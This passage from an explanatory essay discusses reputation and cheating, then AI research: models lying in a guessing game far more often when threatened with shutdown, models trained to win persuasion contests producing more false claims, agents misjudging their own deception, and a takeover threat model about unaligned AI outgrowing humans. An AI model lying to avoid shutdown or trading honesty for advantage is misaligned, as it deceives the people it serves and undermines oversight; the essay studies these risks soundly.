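The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people who break agreements harm themselves, because others will refuse to deal with them. The economist Robert Sugden turned a similar idea of David Hume's into a precise strategy, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An agent using it cooperates with any partner who has a clean record and defects against any who has cheated someone with a clean record. The agent can punish a cheat it has never met, so cheating can harm the cheat even when two agents deal with each other only once.

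How well this works depends on how often cheating is discovered. Suppose that in Ann and Ben's game, everyone learns of an agent's cheating with probability k and defects against that agent from then on. An agent then gains nothing by cheating if the weight it gives the next round is at least 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 0.5 if cheating is always discovered, 0.8 if it is discovered a quarter of the time, and about 0.91 if it is discovered a tenth of the time.

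The bidders faced a k of zero. Customer reviews, audits or a requirement to publish past results would raise it, and so would letting clients freely choose whom to rehire. As a community grows, its members may find it harder to tell cheats from honest agents. A cheat can also escape most of the punishment by starting again under a new name, which may be easier for a computer program than for a builder with a shop in town.

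### Does competition make honest models lie?

Telling a model that it is in a contest may have little effect on its honesty. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) describes a guessing game in which a model secretly chose an object from a short list and answered yes-or-no questions about it. The researchers then copied the conversation several times and asked about a different object in each copy, so a model that denied every object had to be lying in one of the copies.

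None of the three models lied when the instructions contained only the rules. When the instructions added that the model would lose if the guess was correct, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 1.3 per cent of games, Qwen3-235B in 0.3 per cent and GPT-4o in none. A threat to shut the model down if it lost raised the rates to 27 per cent for Gemini and 42 per cent for Qwen, while GPT-4o still never lied.

In matching pennies, a player who couldn't lie lost nothing as long as it could stay silent. The guessing game doesn't allow silence, so an honest model always loses if its opponent asks the right question. A seller can usually stay silent about a product's weak points, although this may also mislead the customer.

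Training a model to win can change its behaviour even without threats. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the winning message. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the model to stay truthful throughout.

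The table gives results for the second version. An untrained model would win 50 per cent of contests against itself. GPT-4o judged which messages were false.

| Task | Model | Won against its untrained version | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
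| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The false details were often small. One trained model said a watch case was silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The paper's abstract makes the effect sound larger. Its most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. The abstract also pairs gains with harms from different training runs. For sales, the gain comes from the first version of the method and the rise in deception from the second. Still, false messages became more common in five of the six rows. The exception is Llama's social media posts, which became both more popular and more accurate.

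Lies can't explain most of the larger gains. After training, 2.6 per cent of Llama's sales pitches were false. Even if all of these won, and each would otherwise have had an even chance, they would account for only 1.3 points of a 5.9-point gain. The same calculation for Qwen's social media posts gives at most 2.4 points out of 7.5. A company could discard the false messages and keep most of the advantage, if its checks caught as many as GPT-4o did. The checks might miss vaguer exaggeration, such as a claim of "high-quality materials", and some of the gain might come from that.

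Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. El and Zou didn't report a test with real people for the other two tasks in their main results, where the audience was entirely simulated.

Even a small advantage from lying could matter if markets keep rewarding it. Suppose deceptive sellers win 55 per cent of their contests with honest ones, and each group's share of the market grows in proportion to its win rate. If the two groups start out equal, honest sellers will have about 11 per cent of the market after 20 seasons. Some will probably start lying before then. El and Zou call giving up honesty for a competitive advantage Moloch's Bargain, after an essay by Scott Alexander about competition that makes everyone give up things they value. They recommend stronger rules and incentives that make companies bear the social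 costs.

A company can't always rely on its agents to recognise their own deception. Bidders in the contract study recognised all their own deceptive behaviour after revising freely or towards honesty. After revising towards deception, Gemini recognised only 67 per cent and Qwen 70 per cent, and they tended to describe the rest as legitimate tactics.

### Can agents with good values copy the winning strategy?

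If a dishonest rival finds a better way to win, an honest agent can sometimes adopt it without the dishonest parts. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considered a very broad version of this idea. The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what people want) could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size, helped by their own AI systems, could use a similar one and gain about as much.

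The name comes from a proof about symmetric board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Both would then be sure to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

The proof applies only when both players have the same moves. Row lost 2 points when a rule banned R2, and copying Column wouldn't have helped. Similarly, an honest company can copy a rival's factory or research plan but not its fraud. An AI that needs neither food nor air could threaten people with famine or a pandemic, and they couldn't threaten it in the same way. People also have to agree among themselves and obey laws, which may slow them down even when they have the same options as the AI.

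Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, saw a basic conflict between keeping an AI under human direction and keeping it competitive. An AI that defers to its users' mistakes will do worse than one that plans for itself, and users may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it.

Christiano replied that an AI can defer to its user while following broad instructions. A user could ask it to make money and leave the user in control of it, rather than telling it to "start a car company", and the AI could then choose the best method. Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower instructions, and suspected him of using the narrow sense to argue that such an AI is safe and the broad sense to argue that it is competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow descriptions applied to one step in training, and that the finished AI would know as much about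 useful resources as its unaligned rivals, but the two didn't settle the matter.

Christiano raised another way the assumption could fail. Even if researchers learn how to build AI with good values, some people may hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seems like a good idea at the time. These people would strengthen the unaligned system even though every strategy was open to them.

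A handicap does much more damage if it slows growth than if it causes a single loss. Suppose that people and their AI systems control 90 per cent of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls the rest. If safety measures use up a tenth of the human side's resources once, and both sides then grow equally fast, the human share falls to 89 per cent and stays there. If the measures instead limit the human side's growth to 8 per cent a year while unaligned AI grows at 10 per cent, the two sides will have equal resources after about 120 years. With growth rates of 80 and 100 per cent, that would take about 21 years.
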